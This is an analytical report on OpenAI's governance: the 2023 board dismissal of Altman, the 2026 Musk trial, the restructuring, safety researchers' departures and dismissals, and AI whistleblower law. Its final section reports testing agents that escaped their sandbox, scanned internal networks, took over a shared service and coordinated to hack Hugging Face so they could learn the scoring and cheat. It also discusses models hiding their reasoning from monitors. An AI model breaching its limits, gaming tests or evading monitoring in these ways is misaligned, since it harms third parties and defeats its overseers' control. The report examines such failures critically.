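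On Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point.

### What the 2026 trial can and cannot establish

Much of the evidence about Altman's conduct comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's purpose to enrich themselves. He asked the court to award up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and undo the for-profit structure.

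The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits of his claims. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

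No court has decided whether Altman misled his board. Even a verdict on the merits would mainly have concerned Musk's donations and the promises he says he received. But most of the people involved in the dismissal testified under oath at the trial, and OpenAI's lawyers had the chance to challenge their testimony.

### The evidence about Altman's candour

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Fortune (2026) reported that in her trial testimony she described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause.

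McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" that she attributed to Altman's behaviour. She also said the board was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty. If she is right, Altman's character directly shaped the company's culture, much as Schein would expect in a young firm. But she was an outside director passing on what others had told her, so this part of her testimony is weaker evidence than her account of what Altman told the board.

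Murati worked with Altman every day. She complained that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), and said he had at times been deceptive with her. During the crisis, however, she had worked to bring him back.

The most detailed document is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because, he said under questioning in October 2025, he thought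 Altman "would just find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear".

OpenAI's lawyer found serious weaknesses in the memo, as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. He had this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. (Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has denied that it fired Altman, and says it asked him to choose between the two jobs.)

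One allegation in the memo bears directly on safety. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. The alleged lie was about what Jason Kwon, a senior legal executive, thought about review of the model by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed releases. At his deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had not asked Kwon. He said no new facts had changed his view, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

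Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the jury a stronger version, in which Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert on nonprofits, to assume that this account was true. Schizer testified that no board could then accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a good principle, and NASA should have applied it to the early foam strikes.

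Four former colleagues who worked with Altman in different roles described him in broadly the same way under oath, which carries weight. But their accounts are not fully independent, because the memo rested on Murati's material and the directors relied partly on the memo. Sutskever and Murati have also both founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, but Sutskever told the court that he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI, so he had a large financial reason not to damage it. The directors' claims about their own dealings with Altman are the hardest to dismiss as hearsay.

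### Altman's answer and the law firm's review

Under cross-examination, Altman disagreed with the four witnesses and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He did not accept that the board had dismissed him for lying, and attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When Molo pressed him about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he has invested, Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

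The company relies mainly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Taylor and Summers chose the firm in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, the board published a summary of the firm's findings and declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the board acted within its broad discretion when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", a line people often quote. WilmerHale also concluded that the original announcement accurately described the board's decision and reasons. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It criticised the directors for acting quickly, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving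 Altman a chance to respond.

These findings do not clear Altman of the charge of poor candour. A board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require dismissal, and the summary has no finding on whether any particular statement of his was false. The directors' complaint was that they could not rely on what he told them, about safety or anything else. The findings do not support the popular story that the directors had discovered a dangerous product.

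Outsiders have to take the review's findings on trust, though that does not make them wrong. OpenAI published only a summary, and The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the law firm had produced no written report. The committee that oversaw the review consisted of two directors who had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman.

### Why the legal power failed

The directors used their legal right to dismiss Altman, but they had to reverse the decision within five days because they could not run the company without its staff, who had jobs available elsewhere.

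Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power. The employees' threat to leave became credible once Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman. They wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. If they left, the board would keep its charter and mission but have almost nobody to carry them out. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return.

Employees had money at stake as well. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and The Information reported that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk. It went ahead after he returned. The independent directors owned no shares, as the founders had intended, but they needed the cooperation of people who were under this financial pressure.

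The 745 people who signed the letter did not all do so out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed it. In testimony reprinted by SarkariForms, she said she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Some signatories must have been loyal to him, and others must have wanted to protect their shares or just keep the company together. The letter does not show how many belonged to each group.

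The board made all this worse by not explaining itself. It accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example and published none of the evidence it had collected. Employees had only that one-sentence accusation to go on when choosing between a leader they knew and four directors whom many of them had hardly met. Like Thiokol's engineers on the eve of the Challenger launch, the directors bore the burden of proof and had very little time to meet it, although the directors had chosen when to act.

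The directors had a reason to keep their discussions secret. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have shut the discussions down, a slow and open inquiry might never have reached a conclusion. But because of the secrecy, the directors could not test their evidence, warn Microsoft or prepare the staff. WilmerHale found that they had not expected to destabilise the company, which suggests they had no plan for a revolt.

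### Sound decision, wrong decision or impossible task

On the most charitable view, the directors made a sound decision and handled it badly. Sutskever leans toward this view. He still thought in 2026 that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", but he called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. On this view, a better board would have hired outside investigators before voting and had specific examples ready for the staff on the first day. The mistakes are well documented, but it is much less certain that avoiding them would have changed the result.

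Altman's defenders think the decision itself was wrong because the directors relied on second-hand claims and never heard his side. OpenAI's lawyer also raised a possible conflict involving Toner. In October 2023 she had published an article that Sutskever remembers as praising Anthropic, and he considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a serving director. He had at one point supported asking her to leave the board, and had discussed it with Altman. So relations were already bad, and Toner was judging a chief executive who had talked about removing her. Defenders can also point to the company's growth since then. It is some evidence of Altman's ability to raise money and lead staff, but it doesn't show whether he was honest with the board.

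A harsher conclusion is that no board could have won. Toner and McCauley came close to saying this in The Economist in May 2024, where they argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The case for this conclusion is strong, because the company's most valuable assets were its people and its access to computing, and the directors controlled neither. Altman could set conditions for his return, including that the old board leave. But founders sometimes lose such fights, and this board made many tactical mistakes. Nobody can know whether a better-prepared board would have won, but if it had made its evidence public and already had a respected successor in place, perhaps a third of the staff would have hesitated, and Microsoft might have waited.

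The board's decision to remove Altman looks defensible given what the directors had experienced themselves, but they had not done enough work to justify acting so quickly. Better handling would have improved their chances, but it would not have fixed the underlying weakness in the nonprofit's control, which failed its first serious test. Toner seemed willing to sacrifice the company itself. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances that would justify that, but he did not think those of November 2023 did, and hardly anyone else at OpenAI thought so either.

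Sutskever said at his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at wielding power, and that a saint would find it very hard to reach that position. He compared the choice to choosing between politicians. If he is right, replacing one chief executive with another offers only limited protection, and the strength of the body that oversees the chief executive matters more.

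### A board that would work with him

Altman testified that he had wanted a new board that was "stable" and that "would work with me". These are awkward criteria for choosing the people who are supposed to oversee him, though any chief executive might want the same after such a week.

In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. The board also tightened its policy on conflicts of interest and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The new directors had far more experience with large companies than the ones they replaced, which addresses Sutskever's complaint about inexperience. Campbell worried that they lacked their predecessors' background in safety.

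In May 2024, as prominent safety staff were leaving, the board created a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was at first a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI said at the time that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

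### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI next tried to change its corporate structure, because investors wanted ordinary shares. In December 2024 it proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have given up control under that plan. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, have legal powers over charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

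The conversion took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). By the trial the estimate had risen to $200 billion. Schizer, again working from facts that Musk's side supplied, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly checking what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether the foundation was short of money for any part of its mission, and he replied that it could have had more. Both were arguing about the foundation's money, but the board's power over safety depends on voting rights, not on the size of the stake.

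The attorneys general made those rights a condition of allowing the deal. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published in October 2025, the foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation, and its chair may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a similar agreement with the company.

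These terms improve on the 2023 arrangement in one important way, because two state attorneys general have now published or signed commitments that they can try to enforce. The old board answered to no one outside OpenAI who was likely to defend it. The attorneys general are somewhat like the second boss that protects the Navy's reactor programme. But they are elected, have many other duties and do not employ large teams of AI specialists, so it is uncertain how closely they will supervise OpenAI.

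### Who can stop a release or remove the chief executive

Under the October 2025 terms, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Altman and his executives, and the company's board, can also hold a model back. Of the three, only the committee neither reports to Altman nor has a chair who sits on the company's board. But its members still depend on OpenAI's staff to be candid about test results and warnings, and the same dependence troubled the old board. In November 2025 Kolter, the committee's chair, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

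The company's directors can dismiss Altman as chief executive. If they refuse, the foundation's directors can replace them. But the two boards have nearly the same members. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and Delaware required only that a second foundation director be off the company's board within a year. If the company's board decided to keep Altman, the foundation could overrule it only if several directors voted against their own earlier decision.

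Altman sits on both boards and, according to Molo at the trial, is chief executive of both organisations. Molo asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question for a while, then answered, "I have no present intent of doing so." The other directors have the votes to remove him, but they would face the same problem that the 2023 board failed to overcome, on a larger scale. OpenAI had about 770 employees in 2023 and has several thousand now, many of whom hold shares that could fall sharply in value if he left.

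## Employees who objected at OpenAI, and the legal protection of such staff

When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, they reversed the board's decision within days. Employees who have objected to the company's handling of safety since then have mostly acted alone or in small groups, with much less success. Many of them resigned, and OpenAI dismissed several others for reasons they dispute.

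### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and teams inside a developer compete for it, so this promise was more concrete than most statements about safety.

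Both leaders resigned in May 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. That week OpenAI closed the team and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

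Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never received the promised computing power. A breach is hard to prove because OpenAI had given itself four years and published no schedule. But once OpenAI closed the team, nobody was left inside the company to claim the rest. The pledge seems to have failed both the pressure test and the turnover test in less than a year.

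By mid-May, Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI. Five months earlier, the company had credited ten people on a Superalignment announcement, not counting administrative and communications staff, and only three of them still worked there. Leike gave safety as his reason for leaving, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance. Not everyone left in protest, since OpenAI had dismissed two others over an alleged leak.

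### Who led the work on catastrophic risk

A separate group, the Preparedness team, tested whether OpenAI's models could help people cause catastrophic harm, such as biological attacks. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team at the company because he wanted to return to hands-on work.

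OpenAI then put the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, in charge of deciding which safeguards a model needed. It split the rest of the work among several teams. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, chaired the group. Its leadership rotates every year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head of preparedness.

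A committee can survive departures better than a single leader can, so the change was not obviously bad. But turnover went well beyond one post. When the board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, five members were senior employees rather than directors. Obsolete found that by April 2025 only two of the five were still in the same or similar jobs. By comparison, the director of the Navy's reactor programme has an eight-year term.

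New employees may not know what their predecessors promised. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether the company had kept its promises. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework that April, it dropped an earlier promise to test models after fine-tuning (further training) in risky fields such as bioengineering. Steven Adler, who had already left the safety staff, welcomed the update overall but criticised OpenAI for dropping the promise quietly.

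### The exit agreements

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he wanted to be free to say so. OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Under the terms that Vox revealed that May, anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose equity that had already vested.

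The secrecy made the arrangement more effective because outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because a contract required it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

After Vox's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published documents that gave the company similar powers, including some that Altman had signed in April 2023. He may have signed without reading the clause, but he was responsible for a contract that his staff had to sign. OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where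 the promise was mutual. It later said that former staff could join its share sales on the same terms as current staff, which mattered because shares in a private company are hard to sell otherwise.

The threat probably worked even though OpenAI never carried it out. People who have left since then have often criticised the company openly, as David Robinson did. Miles Brundage, who resigned as its senior adviser on AGI readiness in October 2024, wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI. One researcher who was willing to lose a fortune achieved more here than the board's oversight had. A safeguard that depends on someone taking such a risk will not work often.

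### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in separate meetings that all began at 2 p.m. Korbak worked on the safety team, and Balesni and Wang worked on alignment. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, OpenAI's first explanation was that they had handled sensitive information outside approved procedures.

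In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that argued for keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed it. Current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and people can read those steps to look for signs of misbehaviour. A different design could let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

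In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. According to the Wall Street Journal's later account, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni posted it in an internal channel and helped write a similar proposal. Balesni says that he discussed this with a board member and a senior executive, that he had permission to speak to Greenblatt, and that he sent him a version without company secrets.

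Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that was investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", though he also worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal,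 an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies having given The Information anything confidential, and the three researchers deny having shared OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company.

They each describe a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express (2026). Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at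 once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its reason for dismissing Wang especially unclear.

On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board and three of its safety bodies. They wrote that they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms, and that their former colleagues no longer knew what they were allowed to do with outside experts. Korbak said he believed OpenAI had dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni told his followers that all three had put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to Scripps News.

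OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. They stood by the finding about sensitive information and said there had also been a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, which they said staff did every day. They agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry.

### Why the truth may matter less to colleagues

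Outsiders can't establish whether any of the three leaked anything, because OpenAI has not released its evidence. They also don't know whether the company would have dismissed less outspoken employees for the same conduct. The spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak said that disappearing messages are a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley.

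Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought the reasons given to the researchers were so weak and so different from one another that they looked like pretexts. The Journal's account makes the crudest version of that theory less likely, since a news article had appeared and most companies would have looked for its source. But it does not settle the matter, because the people who talk most to outside safety researchers are natural suspects in a leak inquiry, and at OpenAI some of them did so as part of their job. They could have lost their jobs because of their safety work even if nobody in management wanted to punish it.

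OpenAI also has fair reasons for saying little. Employment disputes are normally private, and if a company can't keep its model designs secret, careless developers or hostile governments could copy them.

But the remaining staff have much the same information as everybody else. Those who believe OpenAI have learned that they can lose their jobs for talking to outside researchers if they cross a line the company hasn't explained, and those who believe the researchers have learned that they can lose their jobs for objecting. Either way, it is safer to say less. The three researchers say this is already happening, and although they have an obvious interest in saying so, it is what Edmondson's work would predict.

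Clear rules would help without revealing any secrets. Korbak wants companies to write down how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic did something similar for the METR staff it agreed to embed, telling its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

Earlier cases at OpenAI were just as hard to judge. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on Superalignment, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned product. It said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against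 a colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. It would be almost as hard for an innocent company to disprove it.

### Staff acting together

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other channels have failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

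Two years later, staff were much more willing to sign. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition. That summer, Wang and other staff of leading developers called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. By September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed pacing the frontier, though the Hugging Face incident and a public resignation at Anthropic had happened in between.

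That resignation was by Jacob Coxon, who attacked Anthropic's safety practices as he left. Several colleagues still at the company publicly endorsed his concerns. Curi reported that OpenAI employees said they had helped push their company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent auditing in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI said that its policy positions come from what it sees in its own technology. Curi noted that executives were adapting to a political backlash, so they might have made some of these changes anyway.

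Axios returned to the subject on 24 November, after speaking to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. According to Mint, researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over whether to keep developing the most advanced models, and some staff wanted to pause training. Some also doubted that management took safety seriously. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian summary of the same report, adds that people at the companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratory. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements and Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of training, but neither announced a general halt.

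### When staff have bargaining power

Frontier developers need a small number of researchers who are very hard to replace. In 2025 companies offered the best of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. Wiblin similarly argues that staff pressure works partly because companies fear looking like the villains to the people they want to hire.

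Employees have this power mostly as a group. OpenAI had to give way to almost its whole staff in 2023, but it was able to dismiss three safety researchers the day before Curi's article appeared. Safety staff are probably in a weaker position than researchers who make models more capable, because losing safety staff does not directly delay a product. A company also gives up far less by making the concessions employees have won so far, such as cancelling a donation or supporting a state bill, than it would by stopping a training run.

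Employees who resign give up their leverage. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the people who care most about quality leave first, an organisation loses the critics it most needs. OpenAI lost many of its most safety-minded employees in 2024, and they took no part in the debates that followed. A departure can still hurt the company if the person joins a rival, as Leike and John Schulman did in moving to Anthropic, or if the public explanation is as widely read as Coxon's.

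Owning shares can make it easier or harder for employees to object. A rich researcher can afford to quit, and some now have vesting schedules that let them keep more of their shares if they leave. But people with large unsold holdings may resent a colleague who asks for a delay. A private company also has a say in when employees can sell. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its employees will depend less on the company's goodwill once they can sell freely, but until then they can see every day how much caution costs them in share value.

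Automated research is the larger threat to this kind of employee pressure. According to Exame, the companies' unreleased models are better at AI research than any released system. If models come to do most of the work that scarce researchers do now, a developer could continue without the employees who object. Fewer people would also see what was happening inside the company. The employees who supervise the models might become more important for a time, but there would be fewer of them and the company could choose them more carefully. Staff who want binding commitments therefore have a reason to ask for them soon.

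### What the law protects

Employees differ in bargaining power, and a junior one with a serious warning may have none. Whistleblower law is supposed to protect that person. In the United States, private-sector workers depend on a patchwork of statutes, most of which protect people who report lawbreaking. But much of what worries AI researchers is legal. For example, no statute forbids a developer from adopting a design that makes its model's reasoning harder to read.

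| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Danger that breaks no law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk | Only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage |
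| EU Whistleblower Directive, as extended to the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learned of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, now including the AI Act | No protection, unless the conduct also breaches one of the act's general duties |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal a model, or failure to respond to a danger | Yes, if the employer has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |

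SB 53 lets covered employees report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the act may not protect an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents, even if they report the same danger as a colleague on the safety team. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards. The damage threshold also excludes many risks. An employee who had warned the state about GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025 would have struggled to show a risk of 50 deaths from a single incident.

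The EU's whistleblower directive covers many more people, and it protects someone who goes to the press if official channels fail or the danger is imminent. It began to apply to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. A worker could argue that ignoring a serious danger is such a breach, because the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. However, the directive works through the national laws of EU members, and most frontier researchers work in California or London, so few of them are likely to benefit.

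Unlike most American states, New York has a whistleblower law that protects some private employees who report a danger to the public, and in September 2026 its attorney general, Letitia James, invited people with knowledge of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* explains. Since Anthropic's listing, its staff have also been covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. The act might protect someone who reported that the company had misled investors about safety, but not someone who objected that it was continuing despite a danger it had honestly disclosed.

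### The federal bill and its gaps

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

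The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report to a regulator, the Justice Department, Congress or someone at the company with the power to act. They would need only a reasonable belief that what they report is true. If the employer retaliated, they could complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

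Federal law has for decades used the bill's standard of "substantial and specific danger" to protect government employees. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the added condition that the employer failed "to appropriately respond". The employee would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and a company could cite almost any response as a defence. They want Congress to delete the phrase. That seems right, because employees often learn of a danger without knowing what senior managers have done about it.

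They also found that the bill leaves out people at outside evaluators such as METR, who may test a model under a partnership without being employed by or under contract with its developer. Narrow definitions like this have undermined whistleblower law before. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress later widened that law.

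Gitau and colleagues would also protect reports of breaches of state AI laws, explicitly include equity among the remedies and fine companies up to 1 per cent of their worldwide revenue. They would presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. Employers could reasonably object that this would give a worker who expects to be dismissed for poor performance a reason to file a report first. Fear of losing trade secrets is a weaker objection to the current bill, which protects only reports made to the company itself or to the government.

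That limit would have left Kokotajlo without much help in 2024. He wanted to criticise OpenAI in public, and the bill would only have stopped the company from using his exit agreement against him for reporting to the government or a manager. The bill also does not specify whether a court could restore lost equity.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang would have had a better chance. The bill would not cover their messages to Greenblatt and METR, but it might cover their warnings to managers if they reasonably believed that the company was failing to respond to a serious danger. They would need to show that those warnings contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. SB 53 already uses a similar test, but covers only employees who meet its narrow definition and dangers above its threshold. A case under either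 law could require OpenAI to show its evidence to someone outside the company.

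## How OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident

Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had been the company's main contact for outsiders investigating a serious failure that July. OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) could hack. The agents should have had no access to the internet or to one another, but they reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

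Nobody at OpenAI wanted the incident to happen, but staff had several chances to stop the tests beforehand. Because the company has also published an unusual amount about its response, the incident is a good test of how OpenAI learns from its mistakes.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. By its account, staff had these warnings before the agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July:

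| Date | What the agents did | What staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training, helped by tips on an improvised message board | An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network during a hacking test | Responders traced the alert to the test and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
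| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared internal service that they had controlled for more than a week | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down, rebuilt it and closed the holes they knew about |

Staff restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents found another way onto the internet the next day. OpenAI seems to have treated the takeover as a software fault, which it fixed and reported to the vendor, rather than as evidence of what the agents would do if they got another chance.

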